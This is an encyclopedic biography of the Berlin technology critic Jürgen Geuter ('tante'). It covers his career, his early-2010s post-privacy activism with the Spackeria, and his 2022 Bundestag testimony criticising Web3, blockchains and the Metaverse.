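# Jürgen Geuter (tante): career, writing and public views on technology

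## Training, jobs and the names he gives his work

Jürgen Geuter is a German computer scientist and technology critic based in Berlin. He writes, speaks and posts as tante, German for "aunt", about how digital technology affects politics and social life. In the early 2010s he belonged to the Spackeria, a German group critical of data protection. In December 2022 the Bundestag, the German parliament, called him as an expert on Web3 and the Metaverse. Web3 is a proposed decentralised internet that would run on blockchains, which are ledgers shared across many computers. The Metaverse is a proposed network of immersive virtual worlds.

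Readers today will most likely encounter Geuter in debates about AI. In September 2026 the German economics magazine Surplus introduced him as a tech critic in an interview titled *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* (2026), or "AI means more work in the end". The interview covers the hype around generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code) and how companies can resist it. *KI* (2024), which he wrote for a December 2024 issue of PROKLA, a German journal of critical social science, argues that much of what organisations adopt as AI is innovation in name only. The editors filed it under "Einsprüche" ("objections").

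This account draws on official documents, interviews, speaker profiles and essays published outside Geuter's own blog, but not on the blog itself. Most of the information about his working life comes from speaker profiles, many of which he probably supplied himself. The Austrian festival Elevate, in its programme for the March 2024 session *KI vs. Demokratie*, and the European Parliament's science-media hub, in ESMH's *Scientist*, printed nearly the same paragraph about him, with the same five outlets in the same order. Two other profiles, on unrelated sites, both mention that he likes monkeys. Such profiles do not confirm each other when they agree. They are good evidence of what he wants people to call him, but weaker evidence about his jobs, because speakers decide what to leave out.

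### Education and the university job

According to Elevate, Geuter holds a diploma in computer science, with philosophy as his minor. "Diploma" presumably translates *Diplom*, an older German degree roughly equivalent to a master's. It is unknown where he studied or when he finished. He draws on both subjects in his writing. The PROKLA article, for example, moves from how a language model picks its next word to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit.

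He also worked at a small university in Germany, according to InfoconDB's *tante*, an undated speaker profile in an index of talks at hacker conferences. The profile doesn't name the university or describe the job. It also jokes that tante lives on the internet and uses "Jürgen Geuter" as an alias in the physical world. The job's start date is not on record, but it had ended by March 2024, since by then Elevate described him as no longer associated with academia in any way.

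### The post at ART+COM

His best-documented job is Research Director at the media studio ART+COM. The German Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* of 8 December 2022, the list of experts for the Web3 and Metaverse hearing, gives this as his position.

ART+COM is a Berlin company that makes installations, exhibits and media sculptures for museums, public spaces and brands. The designer and media artist Joachim Sauter founded it in 1988 with artists, designers, scientists and computer specialists, some of them from the circle of the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. According to the German Design Council, the founders wanted to explore the computer as a medium of communication when most people knew it as an office machine. The studio began as a registered association and is now a limited liability company. ART+COM says the company is supported by former members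 of the association, employees and management. Its designers, programmers, engineers and project managers work in mixed teams.

The studio typically makes physical objects that respond to people or move under software control. It has built multi-touch tables with its own sensor technology, so that several museum visitors can explore the same material at once, and kinetic sculptures whose many parts move together as one composition. Its research department tries out such techniques, alone or with companies and universities. ART+COM's published project list goes back to virtual-reality work in the late 1980s and includes Terravision, a virtual globe from 1994. By the time Geuter addressed the Bundestag's questions about immersive worlds, the studio where he worked had been building them for more than thirty years.

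His own role in this work is less clear. The fullest description is in *Jürgen Geuter*, an undated profile from the Silbersalz Festival, a science and media festival in Halle. According to the profile, he works on "the conceptualization, implementation and testing of new technologies" as Research Director of an unnamed studio for spatial new media. The job title and type of studio closely match the Bundestag's entry, so it is almost certainly the same studio. By this description, he helps build new technology, though he also calls himself a Luddite.

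The publicly funded project NuForm, which ran from 2021 to 2022, gives an idea of the department's work. In it, ART+COM looked for new ways for people to meet and communicate in museums while the pandemic kept them apart. *CORONA*, an entry in the Pandemic PACT funding database, lists the German research ministry's grant as about 610,000 US dollars. ART+COM worked on the design approach, the visitor's route through the experience and the strategy for the platform. Joachim Quantz led the project. No available record connects Geuter with NuForm or any other specific project on the studio's list. Only one of those projects, PAN Assistant (2022–2025), continued past the year in which the Bundestag listed him.

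The last dated confirmation that he held the post at ART+COM is from December 2022, when the Bundestag listed him there. Elevate did not mention the studio in March 2024, the author's note in PROKLA in December 2024 calls him a computer scientist, author and Luddite, and Surplus gave no employer in 2026. These omissions are weak evidence that he left. Elevate's *tante*, on the festival's 2022 site, presented him as a freelance writer and consultant, also without naming an employer. Either he joined ART+COM between then and December 2022, or he left the job out of his festival biography and could have done so again.

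There is weak evidence to the contrary. The entry *Jürgen Geuter* in the computer science bibliography CSAuthors lists a 2025 conference paper on showing users the boundaries of their space in virtual reality. That topic would suit a research director at a media studio, but the entry gives no affiliation, and the paper may be by a namesake. It is safe to say only that he was Research Director at ART+COM in December 2022, as his start and end dates there are unknown.

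### Consulting and the Otherwise Network

He also freelanced alongside the studio job. The Silbersalz Festival lists consulting, writing and keynote speaking in addition to the research post, and says he advises NGOs, political parties and the German parliament, among others. It doesn't name the parties or NGOs. The mention of parliament would fit a description written after the 2022 hearing, though he may have advised members before that.

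He is also a founding member of the Otherwise Network, a group of people from different fields who work together on the changes digital technology has brought. Silbersalz describes it as a platform that connects such experts. None of the profiles gives its founding year or names its other founders. Elevate and the Bundestag mentioned the network in 2022, but profiles from 2024 on leave it out. It is unclear whether the network is still active, since, as with ART+COM, the omission does not prove that it has ended.

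### Theorist, de-evangelist, Luddite

The labels Geuter uses are not interchangeable. "Independent theorist", the phrase in the Elevate and ESMH texts, means that he writes theory about technology without a university affiliation, not that he has no employer. Silbersalz called him both a theorist and a Research Director in the same short profile. ESMH also listed him as a "Scientist", an odd label for someone who had left academia or was about to.

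Geuter coined the term "de-evangelist" to describe his public speaking. Technology companies employ "evangelists" to win developers and customers over to a product. A de-evangelist tries to talk people out of believing promises they have taken on trust. The term appeared in his Elevate profile in 2022 (as "technical de-evangelist") and still came first in his Bluesky profile in May 2025.

"Luddite" is the political one of Geuter's labels and the easiest to misread. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Critics who now adopt the name ask whom a machine serves and whom it harms, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of someone who is afraid of technology. In *Your life is larger than an LLM*, an interview with the writer Kathryn Carter, Geuter said that Luddism is useful for framing how technology could destroy livelihoods and the social fabric.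 He credited the first Luddites with fighting technologies that they regarded as corrosive. This view leaves room for machines that do no such damage. In the PROKLA article, he counts automatic translation in web browsers as a real innovation, though he doubts that professional translators feel enriched by it.

On Bluesky he adds "Communist", "Feminist" and "Antifascist". Carter asked him how feminism, antifascism and Luddism shape his view of technology, and he answered that the value of conviviality connects them. In his criticism of technology in the 1970s, the philosopher Ivan Illich used the word for tools that people can turn to their own ends without depending on experts or large institutions. It is unclear whether Geuter had Illich in mind, but this sense fits his answer.

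"Sociotechnologist" is other people's word for Geuter. Carter introduces him with it, as does the non-profit Tactical Tech in a talk announcement, *Jürgen Geuter* (2025). The announcement also praises his "thoughtful essays", which sounds more like the host's wording than his own. The word does not appear in his Bluesky profile or the PROKLA note, the two descriptions he most plausibly wrote himself. It does, however, accurately describe what he studies.

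### What a sociotechnical system is

In an undated author profile, the online magazine Model View Culture describes sociotechnical systems as his main field. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work. The concept is useful because the same device can have very different effects when those people, rules and institutions differ, so studying the device alone will miss much of what matters.

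Geuter uses the assembly line as an example in the PROKLA article, though without using the term. The technical part is a belt that carries a workpiece past a row of fixed stations. Somebody also has to divide the job of building a car into tasks of a minute or so, set the belt's speed, and decide who may stop it. Pay, breaks and training then adjust to that pace. A worker who once built a whole component, and knew more about it than the foreman did, now repeats one movement that a newcomer can learn in a day, and is much easier to replace. None of this follows from the belt itself. Toyota kept the moving line but let workers pull a cord to halt it when they found a fault, which changed both the number of defects and the workers' authority.

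In the article, Geuter distinguishes invention from innovation. He argues that the belt was an invention, while the innovation was the radical change in how people organised and carried out work, and in who held which kinds of power over it. He takes the distinction from a standard German business dictionary, which ties innovation to technical, social and economic change. By this test, which he can apply to any new product, a device's novelty counts for little unless the organisation of work or power changes too.

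In his talk for Tactical Tech, Geuter used the same idea to analyze public debate. He proposed to start from a system's actual properties and its effects in the world. People usually discuss a technology's opportunities and risks instead, assuming that technical progress leads to a better future and needs at most some regulation. For the assembly line, his approach would mean asking who sets the speed of the conveyor belts rather than whether they are an opportunity for industry.

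He may have modelled such systems before writing about them as a critic. The CSAuthors entry that lists the virtual-reality paper also lists *Towards An Executable Sociotechnical Model For Product Development And Engineering Systems* (Hahn and Geuter, 2014). It proposed a way to simulate product development teams, which Hahn and Geuter said are hard to analyse because of the skills and traits of individual members. The topic is close to his, and the date could fit the university job, but here too only the name links the paper to tante.

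### Where he publishes and posts

His profiles list the German outlets Der Spiegel and Spiegel Online, Die Zeit and its website, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the technology news site Golem. He also published an article in the academic journal PROKLA. His English-language outlets are boundary 2, a journal of literature and theory, and Model View Culture, which published his essay "Engineering To Death in COVID-19". The profiles also list WIRED and VICE, including VICE's technology section Motherboard, but both brands had German editions, so his articles for them may not have been in English. The profiles name no individual article for most of these outlets and don't indicate how often he wrote for each.

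He posts on Bluesky and on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. His Mastodon account is on the server of nettime, a mailing list on internet culture that dates from the 1990s. On Bluesky, tante warns that he may miss direct messages because his software cannot display what he calls proprietary extensions of the protocol.

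## Post-privacy and the Spackeria, 2011 to 2012

Geuter first drew attention in German internet politics as a critic of data protection. In the early 2010s he argued for post-privacy, the idea of a society in which privacy has largely gone and data protection no longer works. The position was unpopular among internet activists, whose movement had grown out of defending privacy. In *Zehn Jahre Netzbewegung* ("Ten years of the net movement"), the social scientist Kathrin Ganz (2015) traces that movement to 2005, when hackers and civil-rights campaigners formed an alliance against data retention, the blanket storage of records of who communicates with whom. The alliance challenged Germany's data retention law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck it down in March 2010. By November 2011 a few activists had founded the Spackeria.

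### What post-privacy writers claimed

Post-privacy combines three claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that people are losing control over who knows what about them. The second is that data protection law cannot give them that control back. The third is that a more open society could be better than one that relies on privacy.

Ganz illustrates the loss of control with WhatsApp. When people let the app read the address books on their phones, the company also receives the numbers of friends who never agreed to this. Ganz uses the example against Constanze Kurz and Frank Rieger, two speakers of the Chaos Computer Club, who warned in a 2011 book that dealing with people who lack "privacy manners" could be as risky as intimacy with people who habitually refuse safe sex. Ganz replies that this advice is much harder to follow than advice to practise safer sex, because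 a person can hardly stop acquaintances from sharing a phone number.

The legal claim challenged informational self-determination, a standard the Constitutional Court set in 1983. It requires that people be able to know which data others collect about them and what happens to it. Germany's data protection laws dated from the 1970s, when electronic data processing was new. Post-privacy activists thought such regulation had become a farce by the 2010s.

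In Ganz's account, they also argued that sharing data gives everyone more information and more chances to form networks. People who were open about themselves could find others like them and escape the pressure to conform. This was supposed to create solidarity among people without power, who would then force the powerful to become transparent too. The last step is the weakest, because people don't gain any means of making an intelligence service transparent by hiding nothing themselves.

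Christian Heller, the best-known German advocate of post-privacy, published a book on the subject in 2011. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of *Post-Privacy*, privacy is practically dead, data protection at best delays the inevitable, and the end of privacy brings opportunities. The abstract of a 2008 Chaos Communication Congress talk, *Embracing Post-Privacy*, was more tentative. It suggested that the trends eroding privacy might also erode the pressures that privacy protects people from, so that people would need less of it. But anyone who loses privacy before those pressures ease is worse off.

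Many people who accepted the loss of control did not welcome it. Rieger and the Dutch hacker Rop Gonggrijp had declared the "war" over privacy lost as early as 2005. They concluded that hackers should design technology with surveillance abuse in mind, expose abuses of state power and refuse to work for the intelligence services. Technology executives had commercial reasons to declare privacy over. An essay in *APuZ* (2013), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, quotes Scott McNealy, who said in 1999, when he was head of the computer company Sun, "You have zero privacy anyway, get over it." The essay treats such remarks as deliberate propaganda. Heller and the Spackeria differed from the hackers in their hope for a better society.

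### The Spackeria and Geuter's early writing

The group's name plays on *Spacko*, a German slang insult for an idiot. In *Kontrollverlust und Kunst* ("Loss of control and art"), the blogger Michael Seemann places its founding late in a longer debate and names three theoretical sources: Heller's theses, his own work on the loss of control, and a talk by the American journalist Jeff Jarvis on the "German paradox". The art group monochrom retells Jarvis's joke in *Privacy is a bourgeois fantasy* that Germans happily sit naked with strangers in mixed saunas but were outraged by Google Street View. According to Seemann, the uproar over Street View and the rise of WikiLeaks fuelled the debate, which then reached the wider public through the Spackeria and the Pirate Party, a young party focused on internet policy.

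The Spackeria had twelve members at its height, according to Ganz, and by 2015 only two people were still running its blog. She does not name the members. Geuter represented the group in public, but nothing else he did in it is on record.

Even so, most activists felt they had to respond to post-privacy. Ganz interviewed twelve of them between late 2011 and mid-2013, and eleven brought up the debate and defined their own position in relation to it. They did not necessarily agree with post-privacy, and she describes the critics of data protection as a radical minority whose claim to be emancipatory left most of the movement shaking their heads. The sample was also small, and committed activists were more likely than other internet users to have followed the dispute. An expert group of the Co:llaboratory, a German forum on internet policy, also included post-privacy theorists, alongside expertise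 from a data protection authority, for its 2011 report on privacy.

Geuter also wrote about power inside the movement. In 2012 he criticised nerds for retreating into their own cliché, and in 2013 he wrote about the myth of meritocracy, the belief that people who run a community have earned their position. Ganz cites both texts in *Nerd-Pride, Privilegien und Post-Privacy* (2014). Some activists she interviewed defended the rule "Wer macht, hat Recht", roughly "whoever does the work gets to decide". Others saw it as a way for an activist elite to justify its power after the fact. Critics of "nerd pride" compared it with "white pride", because nerds felt superior without considering the social advantages that had helped them become an elite.

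Activists told Ganz that their movement consisted mostly of white, well-educated men with money and time to spare. People with these advantages usually risk less than others when they live openly online.

### The 2012 debate in Düsseldorf

The fullest description of Geuter from this period is in *Google, Facebook & Co* (2012), an announcement by the Humanistische Union, a civil-rights association, for a public debate on the end of privacy at the University of Düsseldorf on 28 November 2012. It describes Geuter as a graduate computer scientist and Spackeria member who worked on decentralisation, post-privacy and "ethics for the digital". It lists his employer as the computer science department at the University of Oldenburg, which is probably the "small university" in his InfoconDB profile.

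The other two speakers had legal backgrounds. Marion Albers held a chair at the University of Hamburg that covered public and information law, and data protection was one of her specialities. Nils Leopold, a lawyer on the Humanistische Union's federal board, worked for the Green member of parliament Konstantin von Notz. Ulf Tranow, a social scientist at Düsseldorf, moderated.

Before the debate, the organisers described post-privacy activists as people who considered privacy outdated and wanted to concentrate on the potential of free communication. They said opponents feared that people who lost control of their data would also lose freedom and autonomy. The two main questions were which idea of privacy suits the digital age and how privacy can be protected effectively online. The second question favoured the lawyers because it presupposed that privacy was worth protecting and that some protection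 could work. No report or transcript of the debate is known, so Geuter's arguments and the replies from Albers and Leopold are unknown.

*Postprivacy*, a talk Geuter gave as tante at the American hacker conference HOPE X in July 2014, is the best guide to his own version of the argument (tante, 2014). In the abstract, he described privacy as a fairly recent social construct that promised to protect people from an overreaching state and to give them a safe space to develop new ideas without premature criticism or discrimination. He questioned whether privacy had kept that promise, and whether it was the promise society needed.

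He did not go as far as the description of Heller's book. He wrote that privacy "isn't dead", but that its definition and relevance had changed and it no longer worked as the central foundation of social utopias. He argued on political grounds that private people are "alone, powerless, and often invisible" when they face corporations and government agencies. An isolated person may keep a secret from a company but can do little to change how it behaves without allies, and allies have to be able to find each other.

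Kurz and Rieger had already made an argument that is hard to answer from this position. They wanted people to keep their options open, so that nobody has to decide today, permanently, who may know what. Someone who publishes a political opinion or a diagnosis among friends cannot know who will be governing or hiring in twenty years. Geuter's abstract does not address this. People need some openness to find allies, but they can do so without making everything public forever.

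### Who pays for openness

Critics also objected that openness harms vulnerable people more than powerful ones. Kurz and Rieger began their book by asking who profits from personal data. Ganz accepts that post-privacy writers noticed something data protection advocates had missed: people are subject to power from each other as well as from the state. But she thinks Heller and others paid too little attention to capitalism. People who must be visible to maintain their networks are also under pressure to market themselves, so their openness is less voluntary than it seems.

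Post-privacy writers replied that privacy had never protected everyone equally. In *Denn sie wissen, was sie tun* ("For they know what they do"), Julia Schramm (2015) argues that the power to declare things private at first belonged only to white men with property, who could use it to keep their affairs away from public control. For people with fewer privileges, privacy meant isolation, oppression and silence. Heller argued that the state grants privacy on condition that people appear to conform, and that those who do not conform stay hidden, even from each other. Schramm conceded that social media had reactionary as well as revolutionary potential. She also remarked bitterly that Germans care little about surveillance because it hits only the deviants anyway, which comes close to conceding the objection.

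Heller's own example, coming out, is a good test. If an app exposes a gay teacher through his contacts and photographs, a hostile head may find a pretext to dismiss him while keeping her real reasons to herself. Critics had this kind of unequal harm in mind. But if he stays silent, he may never meet the two colleagues in the same position, parents will go on believing that they know no gay teachers, and nobody will challenge the head. Heller is right that people who came out helped to break this pattern.

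However, a teacher who comes out, unlike one who is exposed, can choose the moment, tell his friends first and talk to a union. He can do this only because he controls the information until then, and post-privacy writers argued that people were losing this control. The benefit also depends on how many teachers come out, because a head teacher can easily dismiss the first one but will find it hard to dismiss ten who come out together. Heller's best example therefore supports voluntary openness but gives little reason to be relaxed about involuntary exposure.

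One activist Ganz interviewed had a better answer. When she asked herself why her data needed protection, she thought of losing her job, a health insurer taking advantage of her, and people finding out that she was gay or ill. Preventing such harms mattered more to her than preserving the old concept of data protection. For the teacher, this would mean making the dismissal illegal instead of helping him hide. That would be an improvement, but he would have to prove the head's motive, and a school that rejects an applicant rarely has to explain why. Until the law works well in practice, he has good reason to keep the information from the head.

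### After Snowden

In June 2013, the first disclosures by Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively intelligence agencies monitored digital communication. They strengthened the claim that people had lost control of their data. They also posed a problem for anyone who hoped for mutual openness, because citizens had needed a leak to learn what the agencies watching them were doing.

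Two years later, Ganz concluded that neither side had predicted people's behaviour correctly. More people took an interest in encryption, but most did not fundamentally change how they communicated, and they did not publish everything either. They used platform settings to choose which other users saw what, knowing that the operators and the state could see it all. Seemann called this "platform privacy". People kept some control over what they showed each other but lost it to companies and agencies, nearly the reverse of what post-privacy writers had wanted.

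Geuter was still speaking about post-privacy thirteen months after the disclosures began, when he gave the HOPE X talk. In the abstract, he listed "government snooping, and encryption" among the conditions in which society would have to work. 2600's *Postprivacy* (2014) offers a recording of the talk as a download. He is not known to have said that he later changed his mind about post-privacy, or why.

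Criticism of privacy continues on the German left. Timo Daum (2026) argues in *Teil des Problems* ("Part of the problem") that privacy is about property and that data protection rules regulate the business of surveillance capitalism. Daum calls for a collective data policy instead, which recalls Geuter's complaint that private individuals are powerless on their own.

In 2012 Geuter was a Spackeria member with an interest in post-privacy, and in 2014 he wanted to show how people could harness the power of the internet and of each other. In later profiles, such as one for Elevate, he called himself a de-evangelist and Luddite, and emphasised what technology does to people rather than what they could gain by connecting online. He was already concerned about corporate power in 2014, when he named corporations among the powers that the internet was supposed to help people fight. He was also interested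 in decentralisation in 2012, and the subject came up again ten years later, when the Bundestag asked him about blockchains.

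## Web3 and the Metaverse: his evidence to the Bundestag

By 2022 Geuter was well enough known as a critic of blockchains for parliament to cite him. The Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs drew up 18 questions for a public hearing on "Web 3.0 and Metaverse". In question 9 of the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2022), the committee asked the experts what they thought of critics in civil society, and gave as examples Geuter, the American software engineer Molly White and a letter from technologists to the US Congress. Geuter and White were among the invited experts, so both had to assess criticism that included their own. Geuter, one of the letter's first signatories, replied that he was glad experts from so many fields had taken up the problem, and called his answer both simple and predictable.

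The hearing took place on 14 December 2022, a month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Nine experts spoke, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 24. Sitzung* (2022). Geuter said he had already appeared before the Bundestag as an expert on blockchains in 2018.

Jens Zimmermann, a Social Democrat, said indignant citizens had written in before the hearing to complain that the panel was too critical of Web3. The panel did lean that way, as most of the experts spoke of "hype" and only two argued clearly for the technologies, according to a report on immersivelearning.news. Parliamentary groups nominate the experts at such hearings, so the majority view on a panel is poor evidence of what experts in general think.

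### Three ideas with similar names

Geuter (2022) began his written answers, *Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“*, by complaining that the committee had mixed up very different things. "Web 3.0" originally meant the Semantic Web, a project presented in 1999 to make web pages readable for software as well as people, so that a computer could recognise, for example, that "10117" is a postcode and "Berlin" a city. Geuter considered the matter closed. He wrote that the formats were too complex to catch on outside universities, but that useful parts had entered ordinary web standards, where they help screen readers, among other things.

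Lilith Wittmann, a software developer on the panel, told the committee that Germany had put its commercial register online as little more than digital paper, so journalists still could not search for all the companies that one person owns. Geuter did not address this problem in his answer.

Under Web3, business processes and important data would move onto blockchains, and digital objects and procedures would become tradable units called tokens. Gavin Wood, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the idea in 2014. Geuter paraphrased it more critically, saying that every action on the internet would become relevant for tax because somebody would be profiting from some token.

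He defined metaverses as lasting, immersive virtual worlds in which users can act independently. They don't need a blockchain. The name comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, in which people escape collapsing political and ecological systems by entering a virtual world. Geuter told the committee that Mark Zuckerberg had either failed to understand the book or understood it very well.

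Keeping the three apart matters because success in one is not evidence for another. A virtual operating theatre may train surgeons well, but that is no reason to put their certificates on a blockchain. The two supporters on the panel drew the same distinctions. But Renieris (2022), in *Anhörung im Ausschuss für Digitales “Web 3.0 und Metaverse”*, saw no consensus on what the terms meant, and Siegele (2022), in *Öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales*, called "Metaverse" and "web3" marketing terms. White (2022), in *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung zum Thema „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“*, advised lawmakers to drop the word "Metaverse" and name the technology they meant, such as virtual reality. This would have helped Geuter too, because despite his general definition he often used the word for Meta's product alone, which is much easier to dismiss than the general idea.

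### What a blockchain is for

Blockchain users digitally sign their transactions, which the computers that share the ledger bundle into blocks. Each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would also have to change all the later blocks. Hollas (2022) compared a blockchain to a bookkeeper's journal in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“* and noted that similar methods date from the late 1980s.

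Geuter's technical argument is that most people don't have the problem blockchains solve. A blockchain creates one agreed version of a database among a potentially unlimited number of parties who cannot and do not want to trust each other. Solving this hard problem makes blockchains complicated and inefficient. Most social and business relationships rest largely on trust, so an ordinary database will serve most people better, and it lets them correct mistakes. Geuter added that independent engineers, who compare tools every day, practically never choose a blockchain.

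The committee had asked for uses beyond cryptocurrency that existing technology could not handle more efficiently. Geuter answered that he knew of none, though he did not rule them out. White knew of none either. Hollas put more weight on scale, arguing that a blockchain needs more storage, bandwidth and computing power the longer people use it, and that mobile users have little of these to spare. Better engineering might ease that problem, but Geuter's objection would apply even to a fast blockchain if nobody needed one.

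He also set aside the popular objection about energy use, describing the problem as "solved" for Web3. Ethereum had switched in September 2022 to a method that needs far less electricity. He wrote that Bitcoin was the only important blockchain that still used so much, and that most Web3 projects did not run on it.

The main reply came from Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Its written statement, *Öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales* (Klöß, 2022), listed digital identities, electronic securities and supply chains as uses. In a supply chain, a program on the blockchain could pay a supplier automatically once the goods arrive. Supply chains are a good case against Geuter's premise about trust, because the companies may be rivals and may not want any one of them to run the shared database. However, a blockchain cannot check whether a crate contains what its label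 says, so the others still have to trust whoever enters that information. Klöß wrote that companies could process transactions faster, more securely and more cheaply this way, but he gave no figures and named no company that had done so.

Digital identity was a weaker example. Wittmann reminded the committee of ID-Wallet, an app that offered Germans a blockchain-based driving licence in September 2021. Security problems ended it after three days. Malte Engeler, an administrative judge, objected that European data protection law gives people a right to have data about them erased, while a blockchain is designed to keep everything. Klöß replied that putting personal data on a blockchain was a wrong use of the technology. This defence of the technology also rules out many of the projects that people had proposed for it.

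### Fourteen years without a breakthrough

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party asked Geuter about the claim that blockchains were still in their infancy. He replied that talking about what might exist one day was extremely convenient. By the same logic, he said, the state should give him several million because his cooking might save the world in the future. He accepted that governments sometimes have good reason to help a technology take the last step to market. But blockchains were 14 years old, hardly younger than the iPhone, and in his view their promoters had nothing to show except scams.

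The other side also argued from history. Ludwig Siegele, who had written about technology for *The Economist* for some 20 years, recalled people saying that the internet would never work properly. Klöß compared the Metaverse to the internet of the late 1990s. Rauschnabel (2022), in *Anhörung zum Thema Web 3.0 und Metaverse*, wrote that people often overestimate the risks of new technologies, as they did with mobile phones. All three chose technologies that succeeded, while Geuter chose Second Life, a failed virtual world on which companies wasted money in the late 2000s.

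Geuter told the committee that virtual reality had been expected to take off for 30 years without winning over the general public, yet he still called it a great technology for architects and designers. Slow adoption counts against blockchains only if they lack a similar niche, so the argument from slow adoption depends on his technical argument.

### Who would gain power

Klöß promised that Web3 would let people manage their own digital identities and own what they create without depending on a central authority, which could make the internet more transparent and democratic. Geuter answered that the large infrastructure companies in Web3 had the same backers as Facebook and Twitter, such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Geuter said project leaders and programmers would set the rules, and everyone else would live under what he called the law of the strongest, in this case the most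 technically competent. Parliaments and courts could do little about it, he added, because the platforms were built to evade regulation.

With 45 seconds left, Domscheit-Berg asked him whether decentralisation would make everything better. He called it a sham. Even people behind MakerDAO, a well-known project in which token holders vote, admitted that decentralised voting did not work, he said, because the questions were too complex and everyone ended up voting with the project leader. (The Bundestag record has him saying that no large project is seriously "centralised", evidently a slip for "decentralised".)

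White explained the problem more precisely by distinguishing between spreading out computers and spreading out power. Amazon's cloud service also runs on thousands of servers around the world, but nobody calls it decentralised. In Web3, control usually goes to whoever holds the most tokens, often founders, venture capitalists or people who were already very rich.

Siegele agreed with most of this but did not want to give up. He argued that digital markets tend towards monopoly and that Europe needs technologies that offer a way out, perhaps including blockchains. One of his examples, the social network Mastodon, works without a blockchain, so it supports his case for decentralised services better than his case for Web3.

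Geuter was more sceptical about decentralisation itself. He wrote that it always sounds good, but that people should say what they want to decentralise and why. He argued, for example, that systems with some central authority legitimised by elections have a clear advantage at enforcing human rights. This fits his earlier complaint about the powerlessness of isolated individuals, since Web3 would give each of them a digital wallet without giving them allies.

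### The customer as her own bank

In his most concrete argument, Geuter told the hearing that an ordinary user who manages her own tokens suddenly becomes her own head of technology, security and legal compliance, although she may only want to buy a packet of tea online. If she clicks on a false link and a thief empties her wallet, she cannot ring anyone to reverse the transaction. A bank employs specialists to prevent such losses and can often correct mistakes. The committee had described what users give up as "convenience", a word Geuter thought badly understated the loss.

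Klöß disagreed, arguing that users would see an ordinary app and need not notice the underlying technology. Klöß also argued that many of the disasters White had collected on her website came from phishing or from people mishandling their keys, not from faults in the technology itself. Rauschnabel also attributed many Web3 risks to user error. But people will always click on false links, and a system that makes such an everyday mistake irreversible has a design problem even if the user is at fault.

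Making apps easier to use can also bring back the kind of intermediary that cryptocurrencies were supposed to replace. As White pointed out, many people already use exchanges such as Binance or Coinbase because they are simpler. These companies hold their customers' tokens and check their identities.

Klöß had a better argument about people without reliable banks. In countries with unstable currencies, they could store and send money as stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar or the euro. Geuter dismissed the idea of helping the unbanked with a "lottery" that enriches white investors, since tokens can lose their value within days. Stablecoins are meant to prevent such losses, but he did not discuss them in his answer. White did discuss them, and called the attempts so far questionable at best and catastrophic at worst.

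Geuter also exaggerated the losses when he wrote that most people who invest in this market lose everything. White cited research estimating that 73 to 81 per cent of small investors had probably lost money on their first investment, which is not the same as losing everything.

Geuter refused to answer a question from Joana Cotar, who had left the right-wing AfD a few weeks earlier. She asked why he called blockchains slow and fragile when, she said, Bitcoin's network was more secure than ever and an additional layer called Lightning allowed payments in fractions of a second. The chair allowed him two sentences to reply, and he said he was content not to answer because of where the question came from. He could have replied that Web3 mostly does not run on Bitcoin, as he had already written, and that a secure network does not help a user whose password has been stolen. But Lightning does count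 against a general claim that blockchain payments are slow, and his refusal left that point unanswered in the record.

### What he advised lawmakers to do

Geuter wanted parliament to apply existing rules to Web3 and did not ask for a new law. He urged it to ignore the claim that tokens were too new for those rules. In his view, anyone selling tokens to the public should meet the same requirements as someone selling shares. Exchanges should need a banking licence and have to verify their customers' identities, and influencers who give financial advice should also need a licence.

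He was stricter about DAOs ("decentralised autonomous organisations"), in which programs on a blockchain replace the usual structure of a company or association. Geuter wanted the law to treat them as stock corporations and their tokens as shares. If a DAO named no legal representative, every investor could be liable for its actions, which would give investors a strong reason to appoint one. White doubted that one legal form could fit all DAOs, because their structures differ so much. Geuter's rule would also expose small investors to liability for damage caused by decisions they had no say in.

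His advice seems to conflict with his claim that these platforms are built to escape the law. He partly resolved this by focusing on exchanges, where people swap ordinary money for tokens. An exchange with customers and bank accounts in Germany is easier to sue than an anonymous program. The banking licence is riskier. White warned that close ties between crypto platforms and traditional finance could spread the next collapse to people who had never bought a token. Geuter saw the same danger in banks holding tokens. Elsewhere in his answers, he wrote that a ban on using cryptocurrencies would be ideal.

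Bitkom also opposed special new laws, for nearly the opposite reason. Klöß thought existing European rules already covered the relevant areas and wanted official guidance on how to apply them. Rauschnabel feared that strict regulation would drive investment away. Outside the hearing, *The DSA also works “in the metaverse”* (Jaursch, 2022) likewise recommended enforcing existing law first, above all the EU's new Digital Services Act for online platforms. Both camps therefore wanted to use existing laws, but they disagreed about how much those laws should demand.

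The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which Klöß had said in 2022 would deal with fraud, has applied in full since the end of December 2024. Exchanges now need authorisation, as Geuter had wanted, but under a law written specifically for crypto-assets.

Geuter also wanted the state to stop funding blockchain research. In writing, he said that little money went into Web3 anyway. Wittmann had searched the federal funding database for "blockchain" and found grants of more than 65 million euros. When Domscheit-Berg asked Geuter why the state was still spending so many millions, he did not dispute that it was. He said Germany had missed every earlier wave of digitalisation and was afraid of missing the next.

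### The Metaverse and useful virtual reality

Geuter argued against the Metaverse mainly on the grounds that few people used it. He wrote that Meta had spent more than ten billion dollars that year without producing a marketable product, and that the EU had held a virtual party that cost about 400,000 euros and had five to ten guests at its busiest. He gave no sources for these figures.

Bitkom's own survey found that in the summer of 2022, only 6 per cent of German companies with at least 20 employees had looked into the Metaverse, and none had invested in it. Klöß took this to mean that Germany was falling behind again, while Geuter thought it was good that most companies were holding back. The survey doesn't show who was right, because it measured interest and spending, not whether an investment would have paid off.

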